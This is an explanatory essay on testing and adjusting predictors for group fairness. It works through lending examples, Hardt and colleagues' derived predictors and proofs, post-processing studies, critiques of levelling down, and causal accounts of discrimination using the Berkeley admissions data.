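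### A few numbers that are easy to share

The table of counts has eight cells no matter how complicated the predictor is, so testing a language model with billions of parameters takes no larger a sample than testing a simple points system. By contrast, a test that compared people with identical features would need a separate table for every combination of features, and ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations.

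The owner of the data can also release totals and keep the individual records private. For their credit study, Hardt and colleagues took a sample of 301,536 credit scores from a Federal Reserve report, but used only the distribution of scores in each racial group, the default rate at each score and the size of each group. Auditors can pool totals too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes this for language models, because an auditor working alone may have only a small and unrepresentative set of test cases.

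Totals can still reveal something about individuals when a cell contains few people. The lender's table has only four refused repayers in group b. Adding random noise to the counts would protect them but distort the results. If the noise turned those four into six and the 16 approved repayers into 14, the group's measured true positive rate would fall from 80% to 70%.

### Who pays for uncertainty

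Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring equal error rates gives the decision-maker a reason to predict better. Suppose a different lender has 100 applicants from each group, and half of each group would repay. The lender has detailed files on group a but little information on group b.

| Lender's forecast | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to repay | 50 people, 45 repay | 20 people, 18 repay |
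| Unclear | none | 60 people, 30 repay |
| Unlikely to repay | 50 people, 5 repay | 20 people, 2 repay |

If each repaid loan earns $400 and each default costs $600, the lender makes the most money, $21,000, by approving only the "likely" applicants. In group a, 90% of the applicants who would repay get a loan, compared with 36% in group b. The other 32 in group b who would repay are turned down because the lender can't tell them apart from those who would default.

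Equal opportunity shifts more of the cost of having poorer data on group b to the lender. The cheapest way to equalise the true positive rates is to approve 54 of the 60 "unclear" applicants, of whom 27 repay and 27 default, which costs the lender $5,400. If the lender could get data that sorted group b as well as group a, it would earn $30,000 with or without the rule. The data is therefore worth $9,000 without the rule and $14,400 with it. At a price of $12,000, the lender would buy it only under the rule.

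Hardt and colleagues used the credit data to estimate how much several rules would cost a lender that profits from a loan only if the chance of repayment is above 82%.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

Separation costs the lender much more than equal opportunity because credit scores predict default best for white people, and separation makes the lender classify every group as poorly as the group it predicts worst. Separation also gives the lender a stronger incentive to improve its predictions for small groups, because predicting badly for one group limits its profits from every group. Under equal opportunity, the cost of predicting badly for a group shrinks with the group's size, so a lender may decide that improving its predictions for a small group isn't worthwhile.

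The rule can also hurt applicants. Suppose the lender has the same 200 applicants, but a repaid loan earns $180 and a default costs $820, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 82%. Approving the "unclear" applicants would now cost $17,280. Turning away 30 of the 50 "likely" applicants in group a costs only $2,400 and brings both true positive rates to 36%. Better data on group b is still worth twice as much to the lender as it would be without the rule, but until the lender buys it, 27 people in group a who would have repaid are refused loans, and nobody in group b gains one. Hardt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in the credit data, where separation made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

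The argument also assumes that better data is available and worth what it costs, and that unequal error rates come from poor prediction, which critics dispute.

### What the test needs

Auditors must know the sensitive attribute A and the outcome Y for the people they test, but they often lack this information. Selvaraj and colleagues took sex, age and race from patients' medical documents, and left a case out of a comparison if the documents didn't mention the relevant attribute. If some kinds of patient are less likely to have their race recorded, the remaining cases may be unrepresentative.

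Outcomes can be even harder to get. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that real hiring data contain no definitive record of which applicant was better. Recruiters' past choices are a poor substitute because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Castleman and colleagues instead generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. This gave them a right answer for every pair, but the applicants were invented.

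Sampling error is a problem even when the data are complete. If the applicants in the original table of counts were a sample, group b's true positive rate would have a standard error of 9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 62% to 98%. The two groups' rates are equal in the table, but the true gap could be up to about 21 points in either direction.

Gaps are much harder to detect in small subgroups. *KAISEN* (2026), on clinical risk models, estimates that a test would detect a true gap of five points only 15% of the time with 1,000 patients in each group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured black patients, had 30. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup as "unresolved" when it has too few people to confirm a gap, and using other evidence instead, such as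 the features and the structure of the decision procedure.

The housing study had this problem. Lee and colleagues tested their models on about 70 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one in the full dataset, so the test probably included around 14 women, spread over four levels of housing. If four women reached a given level, changing the prediction for one of them would move their true positive rate by 25 points, more than the 11-point improvement that came with the case notes. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the improvement may be due to chance.

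Larger samples can also leave a verdict in doubt if the gap is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu used 20,000 census records to audit Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on predicting who was employed. They allowed a gap of up to 0.05 between men and women. The model failed, with gaps of 0.0567 on independence and 0.0515 on separation. When they ran the same model with less precise arithmetic, as companies often do to save money, the gaps fell to 0.0417 and 0.0394 and it passed. The change also raised the share of people it classified as employed from 45% to 54%. Whenever a verdict flipped in their study, the gap's confidence interval included the limit.

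More data won't help if the sample differs from the population the predictor is used on. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues got misleading results when they audited a Californian income model with data from other states. They also prove that the error in the estimated fairness gap can be as large as the mismatch between the two populations, measured as the largest difference in any event's probability. For the auditor who invented too many likely repayers in group b (half of the applicants instead of the true fifth), the mismatch was 0.30 and the error in the approval gap was 0.18. If the lender had approved every repayer and no defaulters, the error would have been the full 0.30.

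This mistake, like the extra reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, has little effect on true and false positive rates, but the theorem also applies to those rates. For example, an auditor will overestimate the true positive rate if the repayers in the sample have unusually strong applications.

In the face-recognition audit, the mix of people searched for could affect the results more than the algorithm's bias. When the National Physical Laboratory gave equal weight to searches for each combination of sex and ethnic group, black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7. When it reweighted the searches to match police arrests, their share fell to 9% and white men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The photographs may not have been typical either. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and most of their pictures were of good quality, whereas police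 often search with CCTV or doorbell footage. These mismatches arose without any attempt to mislead, and auditors should not by default trust a sample chosen by the party they are auditing.

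## Can a predictor be made to pass by adjusting its outputs alone?

A lender whose predictor fails an oblivious criterion can keep the predictor and change how it acts on the output, for example by approving some applicants the predictor would refuse. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor, which depends only on the original prediction (Ŷ or R), the sensitive attribute A, and possibly some added randomness. The lender needs past outcomes to design the adjustment, but needs only a new applicant's prediction and group to apply it.

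This can work because an oblivious criterion depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and the final decision. The lender can use the old predictor's table of counts to calculate the table that any adjustment would produce, then choose an adjustment that passes. Passing is easy, since a lender that approves everyone satisfies both independence and separation. Passing while still predicting well is harder, so Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each kind of error and look for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that pass.

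### Adjusting a yes-or-no predictor

With a yes-or-no predictor, the lender has two numbers to choose for each group. Let s be the chance of approval for an applicant with a positive prediction, and u the chance for an applicant with a negative one. The original predictor has s = 1 and u = 0. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives the general formula for the rates after adjustment, which for a yes-or-no predictor becomes

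new TPR = s·TPR + u·(1 − TPR)

new FPR = s·FPR + u·(1 − FPR).

The same s and u appear in both lines because the adjustment uses only an applicant's group and prediction. Among applicants who share both, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval.

Each group can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. As s and u vary between 0 and 1, the point can move anywhere inside a four-sided polygon. The corners are the original point; (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone; (1, 1), where it approves everyone; and the point it reaches by reversing every decision. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie inside both polygons. Equal opportunity only requires them to have the same true positive rate.

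Finding the cheapest solution is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. It has four variables, s and u for each group, and each must lie between 0 and 1. Separation adds two equations, one for each rate. If a group has base rate p, its expected cost per applicant is

The adjusted predictor's expected cost is (cost of a false positive) × (1 − p) × new FPR + (cost of a false negative) × p × (1 − new TPR), where p is the share of cases with a positive outcome, FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is the true positive rate.

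The lender minimises the average of this over the groups, weighted by their size. Every coefficient comes from the table of counts.

Suppose group a is at (0.2, 0.8) and group b is at (0.2, 0.6), so the predictor recognises repayers in group a more often. Group b's polygon lies entirely inside group a's. The lender can therefore bring group a to group b's point, but no adjustment can bring group b to group a's. To move group a, it solves

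0.8·s + 0.2·u = 0.6

0.2·s + 0.8·u = 0.2

which gives s = 0.733 and u = 0.067. In other words, it approves 73.3% of the people in group a with positive predictions and 6.7% of those with negative ones, choosing them at random.

With 300 applicants in each group, half of whom would repay, the average results are:

| | Group a before | Group a after | Group b before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, out of 150 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
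| Defaulters approved, out of 150 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In group a, 32 repayers lose the loans they would have had, and two other repayers gain one. Nobody in group b gains anything. The lender's errors rise from 150 to 180 because it turns away 30 more good borrowers. Yet if both kinds of error count equally, this is the best predictor satisfying separation that the lender can derive from these predictions.

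### Adjusting a score

A graded score gives the lender more options, because each threshold produces a different pair of rates. For each group, plotting these pairs for every possible threshold traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. Separation is harder because the groups must also have the same false positive rate, and their ROC curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

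Hardt and colleagues get round this with randomised thresholds. Suppose a strict threshold puts group a at (0.1, 0.6) and a lenient one puts it at (0.3, 0.9). If the lender approves everyone above the strict threshold and tosses a fair coin for each applicant between the two, group a lands halfway, at (0.2, 0.75). Randomising lets the lender reach points below the curve as well as on it. The lender can therefore deliberately make decisions about group a less accurate, until they are no better than those about group b. Under separation, the best true positive rate at any given false positive rate is that of the group the score predicts worst.

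Hardt and colleagues find the best point with a simple numerical search. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) develops the same idea by optimising the groups' rates directly within the regions achievable with their scores.

Hardt and colleagues compared these adjustments using 2003 credit scores for Asian, black, Hispanic and white people. A lender makes the most money with a separate threshold for each race, because the same score corresponds to different default rates across groups. Using a single threshold instead costs the lender very little, and equal opportunity costs it less than a quarter as much as independence does (see the earlier table of profits).

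The equal opportunity thresholds fell between the most profitable ones and the ones that independence requires. Independence overcorrected, so that black people who would not default went from having the hardest time getting a loan to having an easier time than others. Separation needed two thresholds in each group, with a lottery for applicants who scored between them.

### Why the score is enough

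A lender that starts from the Bayes optimal score can't do better by retraining with the criterion in mind than by adjusting the score's outputs. Hardt and colleagues prove this in Proposition 5.2 for every oblivious criterion and every loss function. Among all predictors that satisfy the criterion, however they use the features, there is a best one that needs only the Bayes optimal score and the sensitive attribute A.

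The proof takes the best predictor that satisfies the criterion and replaces it with one that ignores the features and uses only the score, the group and a random draw. When an applicant from group a arrives with score r, the lender picks someone at random from the people in group a with the same score, then gives the applicant the decision the old predictor would have given that person.

Every cell in the table of counts stays the same, so the criterion still holds and the expected cost doesn't change. Among people in group a with score r, the lender approves the same share as before, and a fraction r of those it approves will still repay. Under the old predictor, this was true because r is the true chance of repayment given all the features, so no feature can help identify who will repay among people with the same score. Under the new one, it is true because the stand-in's features have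 nothing to do with whether the applicant repays.

For example, suppose 100 people in group b each have a 70% chance of repaying, and half of them own their homes. A lender could approve only the 50 homeowners, toss a coin for each applicant, or approve the 50 people whose surnames come first in the alphabet. On average, each rule leads to 35 repaid loans and 15 defaults, so the rules cannot be distinguished by any oblivious criterion.

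The proposition therefore also shows that oblivious criteria ignore everything in the features beyond what the score captures about the outcome. This helps a lender that wants to pass, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the lender chooses among people with equal prospects. The argument requires a yes-or-no outcome. If borrowers could repay promptly, late or never, two people with the same average outcome could have different chances of each, and a single number would no longer be enough to describe their prospects.

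Real scores only approximate the Bayes optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues bound how much loss the approximation can add. The bound depends on d, the largest difference between the share of people above a threshold under the real score and under the optimal one, across all thresholds and all groups of people with the same sensitive attribute and outcome. If losses run from 0 to 1, the best predictor satisfying separation that a lender can derive from the real score has an expected loss at most 2√2·d higher than the best one possible. For instance, if no share differs by more than one percentage point, the error rate is at most 2.8 points higher than necessary. The proof uses the fact that a small d keeps each group's ROC curve close to its ideal position, so the regions under the curves still share a point near the ideal one. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

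This compares the lender only with others that have the same features, and the best of those may still predict badly. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting outputs only when collecting better features and more data is no longer an option.

### When the starting point is wrong

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where adjustment fails badly even though the original predictor makes as few errors as possible. Two groups are the same size, and 95% of group a repay their loans but only 5% of group b do. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether they have a good payment record. In both groups, 90% of repayers have a good record and 90% of defaulters have a bad one.

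The predictor with the fewest errors ignores the record, approves all of group a and refuses all of group b. It is wrong 5% of the time. A predictor that used only the record would be wrong 10% of the time, but it would satisfy separation.

Adjusting the first predictor cannot produce the second. Group a starts at (1, 1) and group b at (0, 0), and reversing every decision swaps these points. Both polygons are therefore just the diagonal between them, where repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. The lender's best adjusted predictor is wrong half the time, because the original one contains no information from the payment record.

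This doesn't contradict Proposition 5.2, because the lender started from a yes-or-no predictor. The Bayes optimal score in this example is:

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.994 | 0.679 |
| Group b | 0.321 | 0.006 |

A lender that kept this score could set the threshold at 0.9 for group a and 0.2 for group b. It would then approve exactly the people with good records, which satisfies separation with a 10% error rate. So a lender that may need to adjust its decisions later should keep the full score.

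But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score can fail in the same way if the lender trains it with a model that is too simple. If a linear model can use only one input, that input will be group membership here, and the score will again leave out the payment record.

The proposed remedy is to train a predictor on half of the lender's data while keeping the gaps in error rates below a small tolerance, then use the other half to adjust the outputs and reduce the gaps that remain. If the largest remaining gap is 3 percentage points, removing it completely adds at most 3 points to the error rate. The size of the final gap depends on how many examples the lender has of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as repayers in group b, and not on how complex the model is.

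Woodworth and colleagues found the first step computationally intractable for almost any interesting type of model, so they also proposed a weaker criterion based on correlations. It requires the correlation between score and group to equal the correlation between score and outcome times the correlation between outcome and group. Darlington considered the same product rule in 1971 for comparing equally successful people. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for linear models that minimise squared error, training without constraints and adjusting afterwards gives the best result under this criterion.

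### Evidence from real data

Cases like the one Woodworth and colleagues built may be rare in practice. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared output adjustment with methods that change the training data or the training process. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one on medical spending. Hardt had helped invent the adjustment method, but he and Cruz took care to compare it fairly with the other methods.

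Earlier comparisons had two flaws. They often compared an adjusted predictor that had no gap between groups with other predictors that were allowed a small gap, and the methods started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt adjusted predictors to every size of gap, not just zero. To compare the underlying scores, they also reset each fairness-trained model's group thresholds purely for accuracy, which they call "unprocessing".

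On every dataset, the most accurate model, once adjusted, matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks, that model had come from a fairness method, so these methods could still be useful for getting better scores. Cruz and Hardt think good models for tabular data produce scores close to Bayes optimal, and that this is why the counterexamples didn't arise. This may not be true for images or text, which they didn't test.

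Their result shows that adjustment compares well with the alternatives, but not that it works reliably. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran one widely used adjustment tool on eight prediction problems, including loans, bar exams, reoffending and health care. Two of the problems used the same law school data, so there were seven data sources. When the tool was set to equalise rates of positive predictions, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2. It widened the gap in three of the four cases where the gap began below 0.05. Those four cases came from only two lending datasets, and the largest increase was from 0.009 to 0.031.

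Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Narla's measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, so those eight people largely determined the result. Among groups with at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

The remaining failure was a random forest that had almost memorised its training data. The tool had chosen its thresholds on that same data, where the model performed far better than on new cases, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007. The theory assumes that the lender knows the joint distribution, and these cases show that the adjustment can fail badly when the lender has to estimate that distribution.

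Even a successful adjustment can have strange effects. In data from the online lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment brought this ratio close to 1 by raising the share of predicted defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter. The true default rate was 20%. Some of this increase came from the tool's settings, which weighted accuracy on defaulters and repayers equally. Narla's study can't separate their effect from that of the fairness constraint.

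*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in education. Colleges often buy software that predicts which students will finish their course, and the contract usually stops them from changing the model. McConvey and colleagues built a replica of an Ontario college's system using 168,550 student records, then tried six ways of adjusting its predictions. A positive prediction here means a student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

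One adjustment almost eliminated the gap in true positive rates between women and men, bringing both above 99%, by predicting success for nearly everybody. False positive rates rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Another adjustment equalised the rate of positive predictions by flagging about half of all students as at risk, far more than advisers could help. Two others, as McConvey and colleagues implemented them, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. They therefore raised predictions for international students, who already received more favourable predictions than domestic students, and widened the gap.

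Checking separation as well as equal opportunity would not have exposed the first of these failures, because the gap in false positive rates also narrowed, from 15.5 points to 10.3. The harm shows only in the rates themselves, which is a reason to check the whole table after an adjustment, not just the gaps between groups.

### Lotteries, losses and separate thresholds

People find the coin toss the hardest part of the method to accept. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) calculated its effects on black and white applicants in the 2003 credit data. On their rescaled scores, white applicants scoring 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one scoring 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant scoring 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one scoring 25. Some black applicants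 have a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant is given.

Small and colleagues keep the lottery but replace the flat 50% with a curve, so that the chance of a loan rises smoothly with the score. In tests on credit and reoffending data, this treated people with similar scores more alike while keeping the groups' error rates equal and preserving accuracy.

Narla found that the adjustment tool gave different results on identical runs until its random number generator had a fixed starting value. A lender that didn't fix this value could refuse an application on one run and approve it on the next.

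The lender can often avoid the lottery. Equal opportunity doesn't need one if the score is fine-grained enough. Exact separation may not be worth insisting on. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of five percentage points in error rates removed the need for randomness.

Lotteries are harder to avoid if the score must also stay calibrated. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies how to keep a score calibrated in each group while equalising one kind of error. Suppose half of group a repays, repayers have an average score of 0.8 in group a and 0.7 in group b, and the lender can't improve its predictions for group b. The lender can equalise the averages by choosing a third of group a at random, ignoring their files and scoring them all 0.5. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does better than withholding information at random in this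 way. They find this troubling because most practitioners would object to randomly ignoring what they know about a patient or defendant.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to something more basic than the coin. They argue that the method can achieve equality by making people worse off, which they call "levelling down". Their main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in black patients than in white patients. Its developers can flag more black patients for follow-up, but this causes more false alarms. Once they have done as much of this as they think worthwhile, they can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

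Levelling down happens because the developer wants equality with the smallest loss of accuracy, and changing the uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy least. Equal opportunity has the same effect in the worked example. The lender could raise group b's true positive rate to 0.8 by approving half of that group's negative predictions, which adds 30 good loans and 60 bad ones. Or it could lower group a's rate to 0.6 by refusing a quarter of that group's positive predictions, which removes 30 good loans and 7 or 8 bad ones. The first option adds a net 30 errors and the second about 22, so a lender that counts all errors equally will take loans away from group a. It would prefer to help group b only if it thought refusing a good borrower was more than 1.125 times as bad as lending to someone who defaults.

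Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. If the lender had to approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, it would keep its approvals in group a the same and approve more people in group b. This rule is also oblivious, since the lender can check it from the same table of counts. The lender would make 60 more bad loans, and defaulting can hurt borrowers too, so someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be. The case against levelling down is strongest in cases like cancer screening, where treating one patient well needn't make another's care worse. But if the lender could make only a fixed number of loans, approving more people in group b would mean approving fewer in group a.

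One objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same score can get different decisions purely because of their group. Whether or not the law permits this, the obvious alternative is to use A during training to reduce the gap between groups, but produce a blind predictor. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that when other features are correlated with A, such a predictor still treats the groups differently through those features. It can also discriminate among members of the same group, depending on how far their features reveal their group. For the same reduction in the gap, it generally loses more accuracy than a predictor that uses group membership openly.

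## Can a fair and an unfair situation look identical?

Two lenders with the same joint distribution must both pass or both fail an oblivious criterion, even if most people would judge them very differently. Hardt and colleagues built two scenarios where this happens even though each lender uses the best score available to it.

### Profiling and wealth

In their Scenario I, the lender has two features. X1 is a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession. It adds no information about repayment for someone who already knows the applicant's group. X2 is a relevant record, such as past financial activity. It differs between the groups only because repayment rates differ, so future repayers have the same distribution of records in both groups, and so do future defaulters.

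An intuitively fair lender would score people on X2 alone. But one group repays more often, so a lender predicts better if it also uses X1 to raise that group's scores and lower the other's. In this profiling scenario, two people with identical records get different scores because of their background.

In Scenario II, the wealth scenario, the lender has one feature, X3, such as wealth or annual income. The groups differ in wealth, but repayment depends on wealth alone, so two equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The best score is X3, and knowing the group wouldn't improve it.

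Hardt and colleagues write R* for the best score without any fairness constraint, and R̃ for the best score that satisfies separation.

| | Profiling scenario | Wealth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Financial record, plus a bonus or penalty for group | Wealth |
| R̃ | Financial record | Wealth, minus an adjustment for group |

In the profiling scenario, R* seems discriminatory, while R̃ seems to reflect merit. In the wealth scenario, R* seems fair, while using R̃ holds the richer group to a higher standard, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

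### Why the two distributions match

The proof uses a specific version of each scenario. A is 1 for group a and −1 for group b, and Y is 1 for repayment and −1 for default. Each group contains half of the applicants.

In the profiling scenario:

- X1 equals A.
- Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), which is 88% in group a and 12% in group b.
- X2 is Y plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
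- R* = X1 + X2, and R̃ = X2.

In the wealth scenario:

- X3 comes from a mixture of two bell curves, each with variance 1. In group a, 88% of people come from a curve centred on 2 and 12% from one centred on 0. In group b, 12% come from a curve centred on 0 and 88% from one centred on −2.
- Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2·X3)).
- R* = X3, and R̃ = X3 − A.

Proposition 6.1 states that Y, A, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. We can check this by building up the distribution one variable at a time.

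**Group.** Half of the applicants are in each group in both scenarios.

In the profiling scenario, R* is A plus Y plus noise. In group a, repayers' scores therefore centre on 1 + 1 = 2 and defaulters' scores on 1 − 1 = 0, and 88% of the group are repayers. X3 has exactly this mixture in group a in the wealth scenario. The same calculation works for group b.

Given R* and group, the chance of repayment is the same in both scenarios. In the wealth scenario, it is 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)) by construction, whatever the group. In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment are e^(2A) before the lender looks at an applicant's record. A record of X2 multiplies those odds by the height of the repayers' bell curve at X2 divided by the height of the defaulters', which equals e^(2·X2). The final odds are e^(2(A + X2)), or e^(2R*), which convert to the same probability, 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)).

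**R̃.** In both scenarios it equals R* − A, so it can't introduce a difference.

R* is optimal in both scenarios because it rises with the true chance of repayment. R̃ is the best score satisfying separation in the profiling scenario because any use of X1 would create a difference between groups among people with the same outcome. It must also be the best such score in the wealth scenario because, by Proposition 5.2, the best predictor satisfying separation depends only on the optimal score and A, and these have the same joint distribution with Y in both scenarios.

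Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above 0. The results below hold in both scenarios.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| **Using R*** | | |
| Approval rate | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |
| **Using R̃** | | |
| Approval rate | 76% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 16% |

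R* satisfies sufficiency but fails separation and independence, while R̃ satisfies only separation. R̃ fails sufficiency because, among people with R̃ = 0, 88% repay in group a and 12% in group b. Switching from R* to R̃ doubles the lender's error rate, from 8% to 16%.

The same decision can look very different in the two scenarios. One applicant, from group a, has an R* of 0.9, which means an 86% chance of repaying. Another, from group b, has an R* of −0.9, which means a 14% chance. Under R̃, their scores are −0.1 and 0.1, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second. In the profiling scenario, the lender has simply picked the applicant with the better financial record. In the wealth scenario, it has turned down the much wealthier applicant, because it requires a wealth of 1 from group a and only −1 from group b.

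Hardt and colleagues defend this kind of shift as "predictive affirmative action", arguing that an uncertain score tends to exaggerate the difference between groups. Here the correlation with group is 0.83 for R* but only 0.76 for repayment. The shift more than removes this excess, since the correlation for R̃ is 0.54.

### Does it depend on the bell curves?

The match for R* requires only that an optimal score satisfies sufficiency, so it doesn't depend on bell curves. Suppose a profiling lender gives every applicant an optimal score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and a town has three wealth bands in which 90%, 50% and 10% of people repay, whatever their group. If each band contains the same share of each group as the matching score does, a lender who scores by wealth will have the same table of counts as the profiler.

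For any optimal profiling score for a yes-or-no outcome, there is therefore a score that looks innocent but has the same joint distribution with the sensitive attribute and the outcome. R̃ relies on the bell curves, which give the groups the same ROC curve, with each point at a different threshold in each group. A simple shift therefore turns R* into a score that satisfies separation. In general, the lender would need to randomize.

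### Why the features do not settle it

Observational criteria, which may also use the features, can't tell the scenarios apart either, because both scenarios can produce the same joint distribution of A, Y, X1, X2 and X3, with X1 equal to A and X3 equal to X1 + X2. In the profiling scenario, X3 is just a total that somebody calculated. In the wealth scenario, X3 is the real quantity, and X2 is what remains after subtracting X1, a number for the person's group.

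A heading such as "wealth" or "languages spoken at home", together with some knowledge of how that feature relates to repayment, would help tell the two situations apart. Hardt and colleagues likewise write that the features give no further insight unless someone attaches meaning to them or makes causal assumptions.

Even the lender's formula could look just like profiling when it only measures wealth. If the lender in the wealth scenario stored only X2, the adjusted wealth figure, it would have to add A back to recover actual wealth, so its formula would be A + X2.

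Arjovsky interprets the scenarios in terms of cause and effect, so that a lender may use a feature that causes repayment, such as wealth, but not one that results from both repayment and group. This fits R* in the two scenarios, but it doesn't work as a rule against every feature that results from the outcome. In the profiling scenario, the financial record X2 is an effect of Y in the causal graph, yet Hardt and colleagues consider it the fair feature to use.

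### Berkeley and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues looked for a precise way to describe what differs between the scenarios, starting from a well-known dispute about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). When the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues examined each department separately in 1975, they found no significant pattern of bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

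The counts for four of the six largest departments, from *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), show how this works.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| All four | 1,758 | 47% | 1,469 | 35% |

This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that the reversal is mathematically unsurprising and unsettles people because they misinterpret conditional probabilities. Retellings sometimes overstate it. Men had slightly higher admission rates in departments C and E, but *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) says that women had higher rates in every department.

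Comparing the overall admission rates of men and women is a test of independence, and Berkeley fails it. Whether that failure matters depends on whether one accepts gender's influence on department choice. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. If department choice is resolving, a gap caused only by men and women applying to different departments is not discrimination by the admissions committees.

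The label is a moral judgement. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that Bickel and colleagues themselves thought women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. On that view, the outcome can be unfair even if every committee was impartial. Kilbertus adds that departments may have put women off through discriminatory policies or a hostile environment. The same kind of feature can get different labels in different settings. Kilbertus gives a job applicant's language skills, which an employer may legitimately need, as an example of a resolving variable, whereas Hardt and colleagues used the languages spoken at home as a stand-in for group.

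### Unresolved discrimination

The formal definition uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if you can follow the arrows from A to the score without passing through a resolving variable. At Berkeley, the path from sex to department choice to admission is acceptable if department choice is resolving, but a direct arrow from sex to admission is not.

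This definition separates the two scenarios if we accept wealth as a resolving variable. In the wealth scenario, the only path from group to R* runs through wealth, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling scenario, the lender calculates R* from X1 and X2, and the path from group through X1 to R* contains no resolving variable, so there is unresolved discrimination.

For R̃, the verdicts can be reversed. Suppose repayment is the only resolving variable, a choice Kilbertus and colleagues describe as a causal analogue of separation. R̃ then exhibits no unresolved discrimination in the profiling scenario, because every path from group to R̃ runs through repayment. It does exhibit unresolved discrimination in the wealth scenario, because the lender subtracts A directly.

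Since the distributions are identical, Theorem 1 follows. Even if everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no observational criterion can generally determine whether the best unconstrained predictor, or the best predictor that satisfies separation, exhibits unresolved discrimination. The result is qualified by "generally" because the theorem requires only one pair of indistinguishable cases, and data might settle others.

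### The role of faithfulness

Some data can reveal a good deal about causes if the analyst assumes faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if every statistical independence in it follows from the arrangement of the arrows, not from influences that happen to cancel out exactly. Analysts usually also assume that the independences implied by the graph hold in the data. Under both assumptions, they can narrow the possible graphs to those that imply exactly the independences found in the data. The graphs for the two scenarios imply different independences, so any distribution they share must be unfaithful to at least one of them.

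Both scenarios violate it. In the wealth scenario, R̃ depends on wealth and on group, yet it does not differ between groups among people with the same outcome, because subtracting A exactly cancels the groups' difference in wealth among those people. In the profiling scenario, group affects repayment directly, yet it does not help predict repayment among people with the same R*, because R* already gives group exactly the right weight.

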